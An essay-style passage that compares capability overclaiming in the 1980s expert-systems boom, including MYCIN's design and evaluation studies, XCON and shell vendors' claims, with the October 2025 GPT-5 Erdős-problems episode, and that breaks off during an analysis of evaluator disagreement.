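# Capability Overclaiming in the Expert-Systems Boom and in AI Evaluation Today

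## What expert systems were and how they came to be sold

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to problems in one narrow field, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking an order for a computer. Researchers at Stanford University and a handful of other American institutions wrote the first ones between the mid-1960s and the end of the 1970s. In the early 1980s companies began to sell such programs and the tools for making them. Both the laboratories and the companies said that expert systems performed as well as human specialists and would spread through industry. Some of these statements were overclaims, meaning that they asserted a capability more strongly or more broadly than the available evidence supported. Developers of today's AI systems face the same charge over claims based on test scores.

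### The parts of an expert system

MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on treating infections, is the usual example of an expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, by the program's designers, divides an expert system into two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores rules and facts about the field, and an inference engine, which decides which rules apply and chains them to reach a conclusion. MYCIN's knowledge base consisted mostly of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Users describe a new case through an interface and receive advice and, on request, an explanation.

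An inference engine can chain such rules in two directions. Suppose one rule leads from A to B and another from B to C. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. Given A, it concludes B, and from B it concludes C. In backward chaining, it starts from the goal. To determine whether C is true, it finds the rule that concludes C, which requires B, then the rule that concludes B, which requires A, and asks the user whether A is true. Both methods are equally valid, but a backward-chaining program behaves like an interviewer, because each question serves a goal further up the chain. MYCIN mainly chained backward.

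Few rules in medicine hold without exception, so each of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (the conclusion is definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). Edward Shortliffe wrote the original program for his doctorate. It had 200 rules then and almost 500 by 1978, according to his *Details of the Consultation System*.

### A consultation with MYCIN

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session about a real patient at Stanford, though MYCIN played no part in his treatment. The 34-year-old man had recent neurological symptoms and abnormal neurological signs that a physician had documented. A stain of his spinal fluid had shown no organisms, and the culture was still pending, so the program had to infer the likely bacteria from his circumstances.

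By question 35, MYCIN had concluded with a certainty of .98 that the patient had bacterial meningitis. It then asked whether he had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY, and the program printed the rule behind the question, RULE545. Shortened, the rule is that if the infection is bacterial meningitis, the stain shows no organisms, the patient has had no neurosurgery and is more than ten days old, and the infection began in hospital, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (.75), *Klebsiella* (.5) and two other bacteria.

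The user answered yes, so the rule matched. MYCIN multiplied the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its weakest condition, which for *E. coli* gave .75 × .98, or about .74. A second rule, which used the patient's white blood cell count, also pointed to *E. coli* and raised the figure to .93. MYCIN combined two favourable pieces of evidence with factors x and y as x + y(1 − x), so each new piece added a fraction of the remaining distance to 1 and the total could never exceed 1.

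In question 39, MYCIN asked whether the man was a burn patient. The rule behind the question, RULE578, needed only bacterial meningitis, a stain without organisms and serious burns to yield "suggestive evidence" (.5) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The user typed WHY twice before confirming the burns. The second time, MYCIN went up one level and explained that it was trying to identify the organisms so that it could choose the drugs.

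MYCIN now listed four organisms that treatment should cover, each "from clinical evidence only". After the user answered questions about allergies, kidney function and weight, it recommended ampicillin (3.5 grams every four hours) together with gentamicin (119 milligrams every eight hours). The doses were calculated for a 70-kilogram man, and the recommendation included a warning not to mix the two drugs in one bottle. When the user rejected ampicillin to see an alternative, the program recommended gentamicin with penicillin. The session had taken 43 numbered questions, and all of MYCIN's information about the patient came from the answers. A reader can trace each conclusion to a numbered rule, and the printed rules include the name of the specialist who wrote them.

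### How people wrote and corrected the rules

A knowledge engineer interviews specialists and turns what they say into rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, traces the term in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) to a 1968 conversation in which the British researcher Donald Michie called such work "epistemological engineering" and Feigenbaum shortened the phrase. Feigenbaum held that a program's power came mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from the method of inference. Much of that knowledge was not in textbooks, and specialists could not simply dictate it because they were not aware of everything they knew. The knowledge engineer had to draw it out of them case by case.

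*Knowledge Engineering*, another account by the MYCIN team, describes an early session in which a user added a rule. The user typed, in near-English, that if an organism was a gram-negative rod, was anaerobic, came from the blood and had probably entered through the gut, then it was "probably a Bacteroides". The program prompted the user to rate the certainty of this from 1 to 10, and the user typed 9. MYCIN split the first condition into two, one for the stain and one for the shape, then printed its version of the rule with a certainty factor of .9 for the user to approve. That factor was a specialist's judgement and was not calculated from patient counts.

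Most of the labour came afterwards, in a loop of six steps:

1. The specialist tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether they still come out right.
4. If an old case now goes wrong, the two discuss it and return to the first step.
5. The specialist tries the program on new cases until a problem appears.
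6. If a substantial number of cases produces no problem, the work stops. Otherwise it starts again.

The MYCIN team considered this loop effective, but counted its slowness among the key problems in building an expert system. The team had also hoped that specialists could add a rule without looking at the others or learning how the engine would use it. But some specialists found it easier to choose certainty factors when they could see similar rules, and sometimes they had to understand how a new rule would affect the whole solution.

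By contrast, PUFF made knowledge engineering look quick. Feigenbaum's group and a medical centre in San Francisco built the program to diagnose lung disorders. The engineers took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections and kept the inference engine. They then drew 55 new rules from one specialist and 100 selected cases, which took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of their own. But PUFF was a favourable case, because the engine already existed and the program's input was mostly measurements from one laboratory instrument.

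Stanford researchers removed the rules from MYCIN and turned its inference engine into a general tool, EMYCIN. Companies later sold similar engines without rules, known as shells, for buyers to fill with knowledge of a particular field.

### Five programs that made the reputation of the field

Feigenbaum and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg began DENDRAL at Stanford in 1965. Chemists used it to work out the possible structures of an organic molecule from constraints they supplied and from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks a sample into fragments.

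MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL. MYCIN's designers first considered a monitor that would warn of inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions, but it would have needed an expert's knowledge of the drugs and a link between three Stanford computers. A program that relied on the physician's answers to its questions needed the same knowledge but not the link.

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was built to diagnose disease across all of internal medicine, a far wider field than MYCIN's. A later version was called CADUCEUS, which Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists among the programs that drew researchers and companies to expert systems.

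PROSPECTOR was for mineral exploration, and its knowledge base contained models of ore deposits. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, lists PROSPECTOR's uses as evaluating resources, identifying deposits and choosing drilling sites.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), where it became XCON. It turned a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a configuration the factory could build, and its first release had 480 rules, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. An engineer who helped bring the program into use recalls, in a comment on the blog post *AI memories*, that options had prerequisites, limits on space and power interacted, and a machine would not work if the order left out certain filler parts.

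XCON was the only one of the five that a large manufacturer, DEC, used in its ordinary business, and the savings DEC reported from it became a standard argument for buying expert systems.

### The companies

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had funded much of American AI research, but its funding began to decline in the late 1970s, and researchers turned to industry. Four companies came to dominate the sale of shells. The table gives their main dates and sums as Phillips reports them.

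| Company | Founded | Founders | Main shell | Funding by 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | Alex Jacobson and Chuck Williams | ART | $15 million |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | Feigenbaum and three Stanford colleagues | KEE | $29 million |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | Twenty researchers, Feigenbaum among them | S.1 | $17 million |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Four Carnegie Mellon scientists | Knowledge Craft | $11 million |

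IntelliCorp started as IntelliGenetics, which sold researchers access to genetic engineering software. That market was small. The company released KEE, a general shell, at the end of 1983, raised $9 million in a share offering that December, and changed its name the following summer. Teknowledge spent its first year mainly on consulting. In 1984 it announced M.1, a shell for personal computers that cost $12,000, a fifth of the price of KEE. That year General Motors paid $3 million for 11 per cent of Teknowledge, and DEC paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group. Inference had no strong ties to the leading university laboratories and found government contracts harder to win.

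The systems shown to customers could be slight. Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a Wine Advisor, which picked a wine to go with a meal. *AI memories*, written by an analyst who helped the company raise money, describes it from memory as having about 40 rules. When the analyst suggested a more serious demonstration, Teknowledge said it lacked the resources. In hindsight, the analyst saw that answer as a warning that the technology was hard to use. Anyone who bought a shell still had to do all the knowledge engineering.

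Many of the founders were the scientists who had built the well-known programs. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies. John McDermott co-founded Carnegie Group with three others. Peter Hart, known for PROSPECTOR, set up Syntelligence in 1983 with Richard Duda, a colleague from his research institute. The people best able to judge what expert systems could do therefore often had a financial interest in selling them.

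A second group of companies sold hardware. Most AI programs were written in Lisp, a programming language that let researchers examine and edit rules as data, but Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a machine to run Lisp in the 1970s, and two companies came out of that work in 1980. Lisp Machines Inc. sold about a dozen workstations in its first year at $100,000 each, and only 23 by the end of 1983. The other company, Symbolics, grew faster. It had 300 employees by the beginning of 1984 and sold shares to the public that November. Texas Instruments, which had bought a quarter of Lisp Machines Inc. in 1983, introduced its own Explorer a year later, and Xerox offered cheaper models from 1985. Some customers bought Lisp machines without weighing the benefits. Fritz Kunze, who founded a Lisp software firm, recalls in the Computer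 History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of pioneers, that the Defense Department told its contractors to buy Lisp workstations.

Large companies also set up their own AI groups. Senator names IBM, DEC, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors as firms that developed systems for internal use. Companies did not always do this to solve a particular problem. Walker (2023), in *Sperry Univac Pioneers Application of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the chairman of the computer maker Sperry opened a meeting in 1985 by saying that the company had missed the minicomputer and then the personal computer, and asking whether AI would be "the next big thing". Walker led the task force that followed. In June 1985, Sperry agreed to buy $42 million worth of Explorers over three years.

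The total amount of money that went into the boom is uncertain. Senator reports estimates of around $1 billion for 1985 alone, without giving a source. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year, and puts 1985 sales of expert systems at $74 million and the market for Lisp hardware at $85 million. Together these are less than a fifth of $1 billion. If the larger figure is sound, most of it must have been other spending, such as in-house projects, government contracts and capital for start-ups. Sellers and investors were in any case looking ahead, and a 1986 forecast put expert-system sales at $800 million by 1990.

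By 1984 Hart had the impression that a new expert-system company was forming every week, and the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence was starting to feel like a trade show. A panel at that meeting took a different view of the field's prospects. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records that Drew McDermott of Yale (not the author of R1) opened the panel by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had worked in AI for more than about four years.

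### Language models and benchmarks

Today's boom centres on language models, programs that learn to predict which words come next from very large amounts of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody writes their knowledge rule by rule. Senator describes that knowledge as extensive but uncurated and possibly wrong, and as spread over so many numerical weights that people can hardly examine it, so the program has no rule like RULE578 to print when a user asks why. One model may also answer questions on medicine, law and programming, whereas MYCIN dealt with a few kinds of infection. Developers and outside testers compare these models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain several hundred examination questions with an answer key, or a collection of software faults that count as repaired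 when certain automatic checks pass. The result is usually a percentage. MYCIN's engineers kept a similar library of stored cases, but they used it to catch errors in one program while they were building it. A benchmark sets the same tasks to many systems, and its scores often appear in the announcement of a new model.

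## What a capability claim says, and when it says too much

A capability claim is a statement that a given system can do a given task at a given level under given conditions. It also needs a date, because programs change. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), an article on how several projects had gone, makes such a claim about XCON, the program that configured computers for DEC. It reports that XCON configured over 97 per cent of DEC's orders for VAX-11 machines.

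The system in that sentence is XCON as it stood in 1986, with about 3,500 rules. The task is to turn an order for a VAX-11 into a complete and consistent set of parts. The conditions are those inside DEC, where technical editors worked with the program and particular employees were responsible for correcting each type of error. The level is less clear, because the 97 per cent could be the share of orders that XCON processed or the share that it got right. The article adds that configurations became more accurate but gives no figure for the improvement. The date matters because the prototype DEC tested in early 1980 had only about 750 rules and still made mistakes.

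An overclaim goes beyond the available evidence, in strength or in breadth. Saying in 1986 that XCON never made mistakes would have overstated how well it performed. Claiming that expert systems could configure any manufactured product would have overstated the range of tasks they could do. An underclaim denies or plays down a capability more strongly than the evidence supports, as calling XCON a laboratory toy in 1986 would have done.

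### Overclaims, errors, forecasts and advertising

Both definitions depend on the evidence the speaker had, or could easily have obtained, at the time. A guess that happens to be right is still an overclaim if the speaker presents it as a finding. A team that runs a careful test, reports it in good faith and later discovers mistakes in the answer key has made an honest error. A speaker commits fraud by knowingly making a false statement or inventing results. Overclaiming doesn't require intent to deceive, so people can overclaim about programs they sincerely believe in.

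Puffery is advertising praise too vague for any test to confirm or refute. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), a business book by Edward Feigenbaum and two co-authors, is subtitled "How Visionary Companies Are Using Computers to Make Huge Profits". The word "visionary" is puffery, but "huge profits" is closer to a claim because someone could check the companies' accounts.

A forecast predicts what a system will do later, so no present test can refute it, but readers can still ask what supports it. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of promises about AI, discusses a 1958 paper in which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. They also wrote that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The chess prediction is a forecast and the remark about thinking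 machines is a capability claim, but a reader could easily read them as one claim. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in the same journal that such statements were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing".

Forecasts can also inflate later claims. Garvey quotes the AI scientist Hans Moravec, who recalled that researchers promised too much in their first proposals to DARPA, felt unable to promise less in the next one, and so promised more.

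### Five steps from a test to a general claim

The broad claims of the 1980s, and many claims about AI now, start from a good test result. To get from there to "this technology can do the work of specialists", a speaker has to take five steps:

1. Score: the system did well on these cases.
2. Coverage: the cases represent the domain.
3. Edges: the system will hold up at the edges of the domain.
4. Use: it will help real users at a bearable cost.
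5. Transfer: the same method will do as well in other domains.

Suppose a program recommends acceptable drugs for nine out of ten patients with infections. If all ten had common infections, we learn little from that score about how the program handles rare ones. The program may also give confident advice about antibiotics to a patient whose symptoms have another cause. Physicians may not have time to answer its forty questions, or the hospital may be unable to pay someone to keep its rules up to date. Success with infections is also weak evidence of how well the program's methods would work in another field, such as tax law.

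Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the five steps, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 33 per cent sure of all five (0.8 to the fifth power). A speaker who goes straight from the score to the general claim overlooks this accumulated doubt. But a program can be useful without passing every step. One that performs worse than specialists may still save them time, and a company that wants a program for one factory need not care whether the method works elsewhere.

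### What authors, consultants and suppliers said

Feigenbaum made one of the boldest claims about the method. Thomas Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that he insisted, and still insists, that an expert system needs only a few hundred carefully chosen rules to equal the decisions of a high-functioning professional. Haigh does not tie the claim to one occasion. MYCIN, with almost 500 rules, and PUFF, with 55, fit it at least in size, but XCON did not. DEC added some 2,500 rules to the XCON prototype, and Bobrow and colleagues attribute nearly half of these to refining its knowledge and output. The rest covered new machine types and new tasks, such as laying out cables. Even the prototype's original job therefore took close to 2,000 rules.

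Feigenbaum's position also requires that knowledge engineers can learn whatever a specialist knows through interviews. In an oral history recorded in 2007 and published by the Computer History Museum (2013), he said they could, and that he did not believe in "tacit knowledge", meaning knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. If this is true of every profession, it provides much of the argument for transfer. But his evidence came from his own group's projects, in fields the group chose partly based on which problems came up and who wanted to work on them.

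In 1983 he took the argument to politicians and the public in *The Fifth Generation*, written with Pamela McCorduck. The title refers to a ten-year Japanese government project in computing and AI with a budget of $500 million. According to Garvey, the book warned that the project could make Japan "the dominant industrial power in the world" and called for a large American project in response, although the Japanese plans included no commercial products. Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI scientist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, quoted its jacket, which promised "artificially intelligent machines that can reason, draw conclusions, make judgments" and even understand speech. This promise goes beyond puffery, even for advertising, because someone could test whether a machine has these abilities. Weizenbaum pointed out that Simon and Newell had said nearly the same abilities were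 close at hand a quarter of a century earlier.

Butler Cox, a London consultancy, advised business managers through research reports for member companies. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems* (1983) introduced members to the subject, and the consultancy recommended that most of them run only small experiments for two or three years. But the Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), addressed to senior managers, left "no doubt" that the technology was ready and urged market leaders to act while they could still gain an advantage over competitors.

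The evidence in the same chapter was weaker than that. The consultants had found "only a few examples" of substantial business benefits, and hundreds or perhaps thousands of applications that were beginning to provide some. Of 104 member companies that answered a questionnaire, 13 per cent had an expert system in operation, while 62 per cent were still developing, testing or piloting one. Many of the systems in use served clerks and drew on technicians' knowledge, so they were not attempts to replace an expert. Butler Cox considered this an advantage for ordinary businesses, and it may well have been one. But a growing number of working systems does not show that they pay for themselves.

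Part of the case rested on a questionnaire that the consultants, Butler Cox, sent to 80 suppliers of expert-system products in Europe. The 20 that replied claimed 4,400 applications, 3,500 of them from just two suppliers. The consultants noted that 900 would remain without those two, but they also repeated the suppliers' claim that nearly a third of the applications contained at least 5,000 rules "or the equivalent". XCON, the most famous expert system in industry, had about 3,500 rules the year before, after more than 50 person-years of work. Even a third of 900 would mean 300 systems larger than XCON, which suggests that suppliers interpreted "the equivalent" broadly.

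Market forecasts claimed even more, because they assumed that buyers in many fields would find the products worth having. Butler Cox collected estimates from several research firms, which put 1986 spending on expert systems at $80 million to $160 million in Europe and $400 million to $1 billion in the United States. Although these estimates of the existing market differed by a factor of two or more, the general view was that European spending would grow five to ten times by 1992, which implies a range of $400 million to $1.6 billion. By May 1987 the head of Britain's government research programme on AI had already lowered his prediction for 1990.

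Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Penny Nii wrote *The Rise of the Expert Company* for executives. A Du Pont executive quoted in the book said that 70 expert systems in routine use had returned, on average, seven times what the company spent on them. The Los Angeles Times reviewer concluded that the book "leaves little doubt" that advances such as AI were dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked. That conclusion is fair as long as it is limited to "some" corporations. The book collects cases where expert systems had succeeded, so it could show that large returns were possible but not how often companies got them.

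Feigenbaum came close to raising this problem himself in *Tiger in a Cage* (1993). He told a conference of AI researchers that expert systems often performed "at world-class levels of competence" in narrow areas and that knowledge-based programs could speed up professional work by factors of ten to several hundred. He also acknowledged that industry had been slow to adopt the technology, and asked whether it had fundamental flaws that were not evident in "best practice" systems. Such systems are a poor sample of all the expert systems in use.

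The table marks the steps that each statement took for granted, beyond whatever score or success lay behind it.

| Statement | Date and audience | Steps taken for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum: a few hundred rules equal a professional | From the 1980s on, no single occasion | Coverage, edges, transfer |
| Jacket of *The Fifth Generation*: machines that reason and understand speech | 1983, general readers | All five, for machines not yet built |
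| Butler Cox: the technology is ready | October 1987, senior managers | Use, transfer |
| Suppliers: 4,400 applications | 1987, consultants | Use |
| Market researchers: five to ten times the spending by 1992 | 1987, investors and managers | Use, transfer |
| *The Rise of the Expert Company*: large returns | 1988, executives | Coverage, transfer |
| Feigenbaum: world-class competence in narrow areas | 1993, AI researchers | Coverage, edges |

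### Builders who promised less

Other people who built expert systems were more careful in what they said publicly. Bobrow and colleagues opened their article by saying that the "flamboyant quality" of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had contributed to unrealistic expectations. They wrote that expert systems were "no panacea for achieving the impossible or even the very difficult", and that needing an expert did not mean one could build a program to replace that expert. Their example was a company that wanted a program to make money on the stock market.

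They were equally careful about their own company's work. Xerox had built a program called Pride to help engineers design the paths that paper takes through a copier. The article calls Pride a designer's assistant and expressly not an automated designer, because some design knowledge would always be missing from it. In one test it found flaws in an engineer's design, helped locate their source and proposed a new design that avoided them. The team had tested it on many paper-transport problems from past and current projects. But its knowledge base covered only some of the technologies that Xerox engineers used, and the company did not expect to put it into operation until 1986. A manager who read this would have known what the program did and for whom, how extensively it had been tested, and what was still untested.

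*Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981), a survey by one of the Stanford researchers behind DENDRAL and MYCIN, listed validation among the directions for future work. Establishing how good these programs were was still a research problem in the year Teknowledge was founded. Feigenbaum also knew that one success was not enough. In the Computer History Museum interview, he explained why his group looked for new problems after its first program: "one DENDRAL doth not a solid piece of science make". He was right not to assume that the group's ideas would transfer to other fields, and the group went on to test them in medicine, submarine detection and protein structure. People went wrong when they extended the results from those few fields to all the others.

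### Names that promise too much

Some programmers overclaimed before anyone ran a test, through the names they gave parts of their programs. Drew McDermott, who later opened the 1984 panel on the field's prospects, complained about names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL in a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He called them "wishful mnemonics". A program would run identically whatever its parts were called, but people who see a procedure called UNDERSTAND tend to credit the program with understanding, and McDermott thought the programmer was the person most likely to be fooled. He proposed giving the procedure a meaningless name such as G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

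The term "expert system" is open to the same objection. A program can easily earn the label. Buchanan observed that even a program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs and pegs, finds "expert-level" solutions. Yet the label can also lead people to expect a great deal. Bobrow and colleagues report that DEC almost cancelled R1, the program that became XCON, three times, because people at the company had taken the name to mean that they would get an expert straight away, while the prototype kept making mistakes. The inflated name nearly caused an underclaim, since managers came close to rejecting a program that later handled most of their VAX-11 orders.

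Some people preferred "knowledge-based system" to "expert system", and the specialist Alex d'Agapeyeff called most expert systems "know-how systems". Bobrow and colleagues doubted that a better label would settle much. They found it more productive to ask how well a given program did on a specific set of tasks.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

These definitions are harder to apply to an episode from October 2025. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a large number of problems, many still unsolved. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them and records which are open. Bloom calls a problem "open" if he knows of no solution, so one may already exist in a paper he has not seen.

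eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts how the claim grew over three social media posts. The first credited GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, with clearing up problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. In the third post, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim, and the wording made it sound as if the model had produced its own proofs. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions. Weil deleted the post.

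A website can list a problem as open after someone has solved it, so "listed as open" does not mean "previously unsolved". The word "found" made the two easy to confuse, since people find a solution both when they look it up and when they work it out. Weil may have simply misunderstood what his colleagues had done, without any bad faith. But his statement was an overclaim as well as an error, because the first post had already made clear how the model dealt with problem 339, and asking Bloom would have cleared up the rest. The model had done well at searching the literature, and Weil reported the result as success at proving theorems.

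Some of the criticism erred in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But the first post had credited an older solution, and Bloom, the most direct critic, said that GPT-5 had found references. Dismissing this as regurgitation understates the capability, because finding a forgotten paper that settles a problem is useful to mathematicians, particularly when the person who keeps the list did not know of it.

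Weil's post was about what GPT-5 had already done, and GPT-5 had not been the first to solve any of the ten problems he named. This was still true after May 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI had overturned what mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years about the best possible solution to another problem. That result may show that Weil was right about where the technology was heading and only a few months early, but a mathematician deciding in October 2025 whether to give GPT-5 an open problem needed to know what it could do that month. A company deciding in 1985 whether to buy an expert-system shell also needed to know what the shell could do at the time.

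The later result does vindicate anyone who predicted in October 2025 that AI would soon solve open problems, and it counts against anyone who took the deleted post as a sign that it could not. The same distinction applies to Simon and Newell's paper. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years later than they forecast, but that victory is not evidence that the machines of 1958 could think.

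OpenAI also presented the 2026 result differently. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) notes that the company published supporting remarks by mathematicians, including Bloom, alongside its announcement.

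## Claims to match human experts on a set of cases

Most claims that an expert system matched a specialist are based on its score on a set of cases. The best-known scores are those of MYCIN, whose designers formally tested it three times in the 1970s, designing each new test to correct flaws in the previous one. The last test was better than most of the evidence for expert systems at the time, but it proved less than people later claimed.

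### Why MYCIN's designers tested it three times

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of blood infection through MYCIN, correcting the rules whenever something went wrong, and the group's physicians were increasingly impressed by its advice. But *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter the team wrote afterwards, describes a general worry about relying on such impressions, because critics had faulted many projects in AI and medical computing for offering only anecdotes. Edward Shortliffe therefore designed an experiment, which he reported in his 1974 dissertation.

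Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious-disease division reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients. Each ran one case through the program and read printouts of the other 14. They judged whether MYCIN was right about the need for treatment, the organisms that mattered and the drugs that would cover them.

The MYCIN team counted the program's advice as correct if experts agreed with it, even if the experts later proved mistaken. Its scores therefore measure how often specialists approved of its advice, not how patients would have fared. The team had considered two other standards. One was the organism that the laboratory eventually grew, but a program might sensibly cover four likely bacteria and miss a rare fifth that no specialist would have expected. The other was the patient's recovery, but some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong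 drug.

The evaluators approved just under 75 per cent of the advice. That seemed low for an expert program, but the team did not know what a good score would be, because no human had taken the test. The evaluators also knew they were grading a computer and seemed to hold it to different, perhaps stricter, standards than a colleague. All five worked at Stanford, where the program came from, and prescribing habits and the drug resistance of bacteria vary between regions.

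For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited ten evaluators, five of them from other centres, and paid them a small fee. The evaluators read the charts of 15 patients with blood infections instead of MYCIN's printouts. Some took more than a year to return the forms. They still knew that the advice came from a computer, and one objected that it could not have "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Overall approval was again about 75 per cent, even though the team had refined MYCIN's rules considerably since the first study.

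This result discouraged the team, which had wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90 per cent of cases before anyone used it on patients. MYCIN might still be worse than a specialist, or specialists might disagree so often that none of them could score much above 75 per cent either. To find out which was true, the team needed a human baseline, meaning the score of people who take the same test under the same conditions as the system, and evaluators who did not know which advice came from the program.

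### Ten patients, ten prescribers, eight evaluators

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, reported a third study with both features. The task was to choose drugs for meningitis before anyone had identified the organism. The team had added meningitis to MYCIN after blood infections.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules picked ten hard-to-diagnose patients from the records of a county hospital. The set had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course up to treatment. They ran MYCIN on these summaries alone, without modifying the program.

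The same summaries went to five faculty specialists at Stanford, a senior fellow in infectious diseases, a senior resident and a senior medical student. None was connected with the project. They could consult any reference work and take as long as they liked. The treatment the county hospital had actually given was the tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then received the summaries and the 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. For each patient, they were to write down their own treatment and then classify each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. This gave 800 judgements, and Yu and colleagues counted the first two categories as approval.

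| Prescriber | Approvals out of 80 | Cases approved by at least five of eight evaluators | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| County hospital | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
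| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

This was a real achievement. Specialists who did not know they were grading a computer approved MYCIN's prescriptions slightly more often than those of any Stanford specialist. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism without prescribing drugs indiscriminately. The county hospital's physicians covered every treatable organism too, but they gave two or three drugs to eight of the ten patients, six of whom needed only one drug or none.

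MYCIN's lead depends heavily on whom it is compared with. It was 35 percentage points ahead of the student but only 2.5 points (two approvals out of 80) ahead of the best-rated faculty member. It tied with the county hospital on the number of cases that received majority approval.

### What ten patients can establish

Each prescriber received 80 ratings, but these covered only ten patients. Even if those ten had been a random sample of difficult meningitis cases, seven majority approvals would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 93 per cent for the true approval rate. A program with a true rate of 35 per cent would get seven or more approvals in about one such test in forty, and one with a true rate of 93 per cent would get seven or fewer about equally often. For a faculty member with five approvals, the interval is about 19 to 81 per cent. Because everyone treated the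 same patients, a direct comparison is somewhat more precise than these overlapping intervals suggest, but a difference of two cases is still small.

MYCIN's drugs covered every treatable organism in the ten cases, but ten cases are too few to show that its miss rate was low. If the drugs failed to cover a treatable organism in 26 per cent of such cases, the chance of ten in a row without a miss would be 0.74 to the tenth power, or about 5 per cent. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual standard of evidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 26 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the team would have needed about 300 cases without a miss. Yu and colleagues add that tests on several hundred other meningitis cases confirmed the program's competence, but they give no scores for them.

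They acknowledge that the small number of cases was the study's main limitation and explain that eight busy specialists could not have graded many more. They also defend the choice of hard cases, since consecutive admissions might have included few unusual ones. Hard cases are suitable for a test of skill, but they make the score a poor estimate of performance on the patients a hospital normally sees. Every patient in the set had infectious meningitis, so the study could not show what MYCIN would do with a disease outside its rules, such as cholera.

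Yu and colleagues also report a statistical test, which rejected the hypothesis that the evaluators rated all ten prescribers equally (F = 3.29 with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, p < 0.01). The degrees of freedom indicate that they used one total from each of the eight evaluators for each prescriber, since that makes 80 numbers, and 80 minus 10 is 70. If they had used one total for each of the ten patients instead, the second figure would have been 90. The test therefore appears to treat the evaluators as the sample. Its result is evidence about whether another panel would also see differences among these prescribers on these ten patients, but not about whether the differences would appear with other patients.

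The test also does not show that MYCIN in particular differed from the other prescribers, since the low scores of the student and the resident may account for much of the result. Yu and colleagues planned a second test to compare individual prescribers, but report no pair that differed significantly. Even a clear finding of "no significant difference" between MYCIN and the faculty would not have shown that they were equal, because a study this small could easily miss a sizeable gap in either direction.

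### The evaluators disagreed with one another

The journal's editors had asked the team to shorten its analysis. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, re-examined the data and wrote an internal memo, which the team later summarised in *The Problem of Evaluation*.

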